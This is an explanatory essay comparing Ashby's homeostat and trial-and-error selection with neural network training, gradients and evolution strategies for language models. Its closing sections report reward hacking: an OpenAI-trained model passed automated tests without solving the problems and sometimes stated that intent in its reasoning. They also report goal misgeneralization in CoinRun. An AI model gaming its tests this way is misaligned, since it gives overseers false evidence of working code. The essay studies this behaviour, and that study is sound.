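In his 1952 paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?", Ashby argued that a machine can outplay its designer because the designer does not have to specify how it plays. He was answering an old argument that an effect cannot contain more than its cause, so a machine cannot play better than the person who specified its play. Ashby proposed that a random source can supply different ways of playing, and the results of games can determine which ones the machine keeps. This selection depends only on who won, which even a poor player can tell.

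Ashby's conclusion was right. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that began with the rules of chess and random settings, learned by playing against itself, and beat one of the strongest chess programs of the time. But it learned by looking ahead at possible moves and adjusting its settings in calculated directions, rather than by blind trials.

Ashby generalised the argument in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956). In his book of the same year, he wrote that problem solving is "largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of appropriate selection", and that selection can be amplified as a crane amplifies its driver's effort. One of his examples was a water bath whose temperature must be corrected 100 times a day for a year, which takes 36,500 choices between warming and cooling, or 36,500 bits. If making a thermostat takes only 1,000 bits of selection, the owner obtains about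 36 times as much selection as he supplied. The rest comes from the water, whose temperature the thermostat measures without his help.

The homeostat also worked in two stages. The uniselectors found the settings, and the magnets then corrected disturbances with those settings. Ashby thought that genes use the same method when they build a simple regulator that then shapes the cerebral cortex. In *Intelligence Amplification*, Krippendorff describes the general design as two systems connected in a loop. One generates possibilities and the other selects among them by an external criterion, and the loop stops when a possibility meets that criterion. The designer does not need to know all the possibilities.

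The gain is real, but a random source supplies only the candidates. Information that separates good candidates from bad has to come from the test, so the search is slow if each test provides little of it.

### What counts as blind

The American psychologist Donald Campbell turned this pattern into a general theory of knowledge in 1960. He argued that every real gain in knowledge depends on blind variation and selective retention, which require a way to produce variations, a consistent test, and a way to preserve and reproduce the variations that pass. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* groups his theory with the philosopher Karl Popper's account of trial and error, and with "generate and test", a problem-solving method named by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon.

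Much of the later argument concerns the word "blind". Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes each idea by the probability that it occurs to someone, how useful it turns out to be, and what the person already knew about its usefulness. On this approach, a variation can be blind without being random, as in the fixed order of the homeostat's uniselector positions.

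Gabora (2013) objects that selection is the wrong model for creative work. Each sketch an artist makes changes the standard for judging the next, so successive sketches do not compete as members of one generation do. The objection does not affect the homeostat, whose limit stayed at 45 degrees throughout a search, and it matters little for ordinary training, where the scoring method usually stays the same. The important difference between the homeostat and most neural network training is that the training does not use blind variations.

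### What happens in training

A neural network is a formula that turns an input, such as a picture or some text, into an output. Its many adjustable numbers, called weights, are usually random at the start. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples and calculates a loss, a number that is higher when the outputs are worse. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this until the training budget runs out or the network stops improving on examples held back from training.

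| In the homeostat | In training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Uniselector setting | Weights | 25 fixed positions, against an almost continuous range |
| Magnet beyond its limit | High loss | One bit of feedback, against a graded score |
| Step of a uniselector | Update of the weights | An unrelated new value, against a small change in a calculated direction |
| Terminal field | Trained network | Kept once it is good enough, against improved until the trainer stops |

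The last pairing is the loosest. The homeostat kept any adequate setting, even a poor one, until something disturbed the machine. A training program may keep changing a network's weights even after the network gets every answer right, because more confident right answers lower the loss further. Once training ends, though, the weights usually stay fixed, however badly the network then performs. The homeostat's relays remained connected, so it could start searching again at any time. It therefore corresponds to a network and its training program together.

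*Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes a neural memory that is closer to Ashby's design. A fast process adapts within the memory's current structure, and a slow process changes the structure when the fast one fails. The paper names the homeostat as its precedent. The memory can also merge parts that have become redundant, which the homeostat could not do.

Training also has the advantage that the trainer can copy a network's weights. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, contrast computation that is inseparable from its hardware with programs that can run on any suitable machine. The homeostat's settings worked with one particular set of valves and magnets, but a trainer can test thousands of altered copies of a network at once and discard the failures. This would help with sudden dangers, which give an ultrastable system no warning. Ashby imagined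 a homeostat that, on reaching a certain state, would release a powerful spring that dragged its magnets off centre. A training program can also reach such a state, but the trainer can restore an earlier copy of the weights.

### Twenty switches

A small example shows how much the kind of feedback matters. Suppose a machine has twenty switches, each either up or down, and only one combination works. If we reset all twenty at random after every failure, the search takes an average of

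$$2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$$

trials. Now suppose the machine also shows how many switches are correct, and that ten are wrong at the start. We flip one switch at random, keep the change if the score rises, and undo it otherwise. When $k$ switches are wrong, we have a $k/20$ chance of picking one of them, so the next improvement takes $20/k$ trials on average. The whole search takes

$$20\left(\frac1{10}+\frac19+\dots+\frac12+1\right)\approx 59$$

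trials.

Changing one switch at a time would not help without the score. If the machine showed only whether all twenty switches were correct, we could not tell which flips to undo. Flipping one random switch after another would then take about 1.1 million trials on average, slightly more than resetting all twenty each time.

Ashby measured selection in bits, and his method explains why some searches take far fewer trials than others. Picking one combination out of 1,048,576 takes 20 bits. If we reset all the switches on each trial and learn only whether the new combination works, a trial supplies about 0.00002 bits on average, because failure is almost certain. A test that always ruled out half the remaining combinations would supply one bit per trial and find the right combination in 20 trials.

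Ashby used a much larger example, the search for one particular atom among the estimated $10^{73}$ or so in the visible universe. Testing a million atoms a second would take so many centuries that the number would not fit across the page, but halving the possibilities once a second would take just over four minutes.

Halving requires a test that applies to a whole group of possibilities. Ashby pointed out that such a test exists when a machine's parts can be set separately. He thought the world was usually like this, and that life would be impossible if it were not. If everything affected everything else, turning a page of his book might change the lights and start the table moving. The twenty switches are an easy case because each adds to the score regardless of the others.

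### What a gradient adds

The gradient is the list of slopes that shows how the loss would change with each weight. Suppose every weight $w_i$ has one best value $t_i$, and the loss is

$$L=\frac12\sum_i (w_i-t_i)^2 .$$

The slope for each weight is then $w_i-t_i$. If the program subtracts a tenth of the slope from each weight, every step removes a tenth of the remaining error, so 22 steps reduce the error to less than a tenth of its original size, whether there are twenty weights or twenty billion. Powers's method of random directions needed about nine directions per parameter for the same reduction. Real losses are less regular than this one, so real training takes many more steps, but each step still changes all the weights in useful directions at once.

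Measuring the slopes by changing one weight at a time would take a separate test for every weight. A method called backpropagation calculates them all together by working backwards from the output, and costs only a few times as much as running the network once. Two weights in a row are enough to show why this matters for Ashby's problem. Let

$$y=w_2w_1x,\qquad L=\frac12(y-t)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}=(y-t)\,w_2\,x ,$$

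where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output and $t$ is the output the trainer wants. Take $x=1$, $t=1$ and $w_1=0.5$. If $w_2=1$, the slope for $w_1$ is −0.5, so the program raises $w_1$. If $w_2=-1$, the slope is +1.5, so the program lowers it.

In the ring of three homeostat units, too, the right sign for one connection depended on the sign of the next. The homeostat had to find the right sign by trial and error, whereas backpropagation gets the direction right the first time because it multiplies by $w_2$. This largely solves the problem Ashby raised with his engine-driver of how a part can change correctly when correctness depends on the other parts.

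Backpropagation needs a formula for everything between a weight and the loss. A kitten has no equation for the fire, and the uniselector in the ring had no access to the connection Ashby reversed. Trainers face the same difficulty when a network acts on surroundings they cannot describe in a formula. They must use the results of trials to estimate which way to change the weights, often by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to a high score more likely.

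### Random changes to billions of weights

Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1960s and 1970s, estimate the direction from random changes to the weights. They are the closest that current practice comes to Ashby's search in a large network. The program makes $N$ copies of the network, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, and scores them all. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that scored above average and away from the noise that scored below it:

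$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\varepsilon_i ,\qquad Z_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)} .$$

Here $\theta$ is the full set of weights, $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise for copy $i$ before scaling, $R_i$ is that copy's score and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. Only the noise is blind in Campbell's sense, since the update depends on the scores.

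Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried this on large language models that had already been trained in the usual way. Until recently, most researchers had assumed that it could not work for such models, which have billions of weights. The experiments used 30 copies per update on the Countdown task, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for networks with a few million weights at most. In Countdown, the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. For example, it could make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with $100\times(6+3)+50$. A model with three billion weights went from 10 per cent correct to 60.5 per cent, while the best reinforcement-learning run on the same model reached 32.5 per cent.

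Ashby had calculated that a large system would take practically for ever to find a working arrangement if it had to reset all its parts at random on each try. Evolution strategies avoid this problem because none of the randomly altered copies they test has to work. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found long stretches of training in which the original kept improving even though almost every altered copy scored worse than it did.

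Suppose the original scores 50 and four copies with random noise added score 42, 40, 39 and 39. The noise has lowered the scores by about ten points on average. In a space with billions of dimensions, such random changes are almost the same size, so they do about the same general damage. The differences between the scores therefore depend largely on the direction of the noise. The update moves the original towards the noise added to the copy that scored 42 and away from the noise added to the copies that scored 39.

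An update does much less damage than the change to a single copy because averaging cancels most of the noise. Dailey and colleagues used 30 copies, a noise scale of 0.001 and $\alpha=0.0005$. In the simplest version of their model, these values make an update about one eleventh as long as the change to a single copy. If damage grows with the square of the distance, the update does about $1/120$ as much damage. But it still moves half as far along the most useful direction as a typical copy, which may move forwards or backwards.

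Even so, the update is a very poor estimate of the gradient. For a model with seven billion weights, the same calculation puts only about $1/15{,}000$ of the update's total length in the useful direction. The method works because the effects of movements in the other directions nearly cancel out or do little harm. Moving a short way towards the best of the 30 copies also improved the model, but less than using the average did. With less noise, more copies beat the original, but training made less progress. A search that kept only successful variants would have missed most of this information.

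The score also has to be finer than the homeostat's single bit. Each Countdown answer may be just right or wrong, but a score over 800 problems can take 801 values. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that coarser rewards raise the number of copies needed for a usable signal, and that some failures with very few copies come from the way the program rescales the scores. With two copies, the formula for $Z_i$ always gives +1 and −1, whether their scores differ by one problem or by hundreds. Turning off this rescaling fixed training runs that had failed with two copies and right-or-wrong rewards.

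### How much depends on earlier training

Qiu and colleagues started from models that already had much relevant ability. Earlier gradient training may have given these models much of what Ashby expected evolution to give the brain. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this by measuring how often a single random change to a model's weights improves its score by a given margin. This proportion corresponds to $p$ in Ashby's search, where the average number of trials is $1/p$. The proportion was tiny for small or untrained networks and rose with size among trained models.

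Gan and Isola returned to random guessing with large models. They made up to 5,000 random changes to the weights, kept the 50 best versions, and took a majority vote of their answers. With equal computing power for training, this mostly matched or beat standard methods, although each answer takes more computation because 50 models have to run. Changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, much as a homeostat setting that suited one environment could fail in the next. Voting let the researchers use many specialised versions instead of looking for one setting that suited every task.

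Later work casts doubt on whether the guesses find better weights. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, added random numbers to a model's output scores without changing its weights. On most reasoning tasks this worked at least as well as changing all the weights, so much of the gain may come from having varied answers to choose from and vote on. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the guessing with 300 random changes and kept the 20 that did best on a set of school mathematics problems. On average, only 20 per cent of those still improved on the original model on new problems, so most had done well on the first set by luck.

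Earlier training makes the search far easier, but it is not necessary. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to train a small language model from random weights, with up to 1,048,576 copies of the model per update. The model predicted text slightly better than a network of a different design that they had trained with gradients. They found that this result required large populations, so blind variation could replace the gradient only with a huge number of trials.

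Those trials are practical partly because Sarkar and colleagues generate the noise with little computation. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. Their program can draw two lists of 4,096 random numbers and multiply every entry in one by every entry in the other, instead of drawing a separate number for each weight. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) calculates that this method loses almost no sampling efficiency for such a layer, and reports experiments on models with up to 14 billion weights.

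*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that direct evolution strategies are ineffective and unstable for large language models, because the number of copies grows much more slowly than the number of weights. It proposes searching only among combinations of a few directions that gradients have already found. The Countdown results show that "ineffective" is too strong as a general claim, but the argument still gives reason to doubt that 30 copies will be enough for every task, especially one for which earlier training has prepared the model badly.

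### Selection and represented goals

The homeostat reached settings that kept its magnets within 45 degrees, although none of those settings represented the limit. Training a neural network can have the same result. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and obeys $dx/dt=wx$, and the trainer penalises any deviation of $x$ from zero. Training will make $w$ negative, so $x$ will return to zero after a push, even though $w$ does not represent the trainer's target of zero.

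Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Selection vs Control* helps explain how ultrastability and neural network training differ. It distinguishes selection, which can try a candidate, see how well it does and go on to another, from control, which has only one path through the world and has to act as events unfold. Training is mostly selection, while a thermostat is a controller. The homeostat did both, because its currents controlled the magnets and its uniselectors selected the settings, but every trial affected the only magnets it had. The test used to select a controller may be entirely absent from the controller itself.

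In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner made a related argument about reinforcement learning. He pointed out that the training program uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led to it, and that those computations may be about reaching a door or winning a game, without referring to reward at all. A trained network therefore need not have reward as its goal, although people often assume that it must. The argument doesn't rule out that goal, since a network that represented its reward and chose actions to increase it might score very well.

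Experiments published in 2025 show that training can produce represented goals of some kind. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a language model writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, they found internal activity that stood for possible final words, such as "rabbit". When they replaced that activity with activity for "green", the model often wrote a line that led naturally to "green". This fits the definition of a represented goal well, because an internal state stood for the final word and the model used that state to choose the words before it. The researchers could change the final word by changing that state, as a person changes a room's temperature by turning a thermostat's dial.

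Thomas Bush and colleagues found something similar in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Its trainers rewarded it for solving puzzles and did not build in a planning procedure. Bush and colleagues could read from its internal activity which way it would push boxes across particular squares, and they could make it follow a different plan by altering that activity.

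Neither experiment shows that these networks have lasting goals of their own, since a planned rhyme matters for only one line and the Sokoban plan for only one puzzle. But the experiments do show that selecting for good results can produce a mechanism very unlike the homeostat's. The language model's original training rewarded predicting the next word, with no separate reward for planning several words ahead, and planning presumably survived because it improved the predictions. Finding out whether a trained network represents a goal, and which one, therefore requires examining the network, because its training method does not settle the question.

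### Wrong limits and missing supports

Two of the homeostat's weaknesses have parallels in training. One is that, as Ashby warned in 1952, a system whose critical states are badly placed "may seek an inappropriate goal". His intelligence amplifier would have had the same weakness. He imagined giving it limits for measures such as unemployment and crime and letting it search for an arrangement that met them. That search would accept an arrangement in which the police stopped recording crimes, unless some other limit ruled it out.

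Trainers have run into this problem. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model rewarded for writing programs that passed automatic tests. It sometimes found ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, and sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it intended to do so. This model did seem to represent passing the tests as its goal.

The search method may also affect whether a network exploits its scoring. Qiu and colleagues trained models to give short answers and found that those trained by reinforcement learning tended to exploit the scoring unless a further penalty was added, while those trained by evolution strategies did not. They suggest this is because evolution strategies improve the average score of many slightly altered copies of the network. A trick that works only with exact weights would fail in most of the copies, much as random pushes weed out an ultrastable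 system's fragile fields. But this does not protect against a trick that works over a wide range of weights.

The parallel with Ashby's warning is limited because the homeostat could not alter its own relay. If the relay's limit was in the wrong place, the magnets settled in the wrong range, and an observer could see this at once. A model that writes programs can satisfy a test in many more ways, including some its trainers have not thought of.

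The other weakness appeared when Ashby lifted the glass fibre and the settings that had depended on it failed. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported a similar failure in a network trained to play CoinRun, a game in which a character must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level, so running to the end earned the same reward as going to the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the character often ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made this failure much less common. Similarly, when Ashby reversed a switch from time to time, the homeostat reached a setting that worked in both switch positions.

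The homeostat started a new search after it failed. The CoinRun network's weights were fixed by then, so missing the coin did not change the network, and it would have made the same mistake in the next level.
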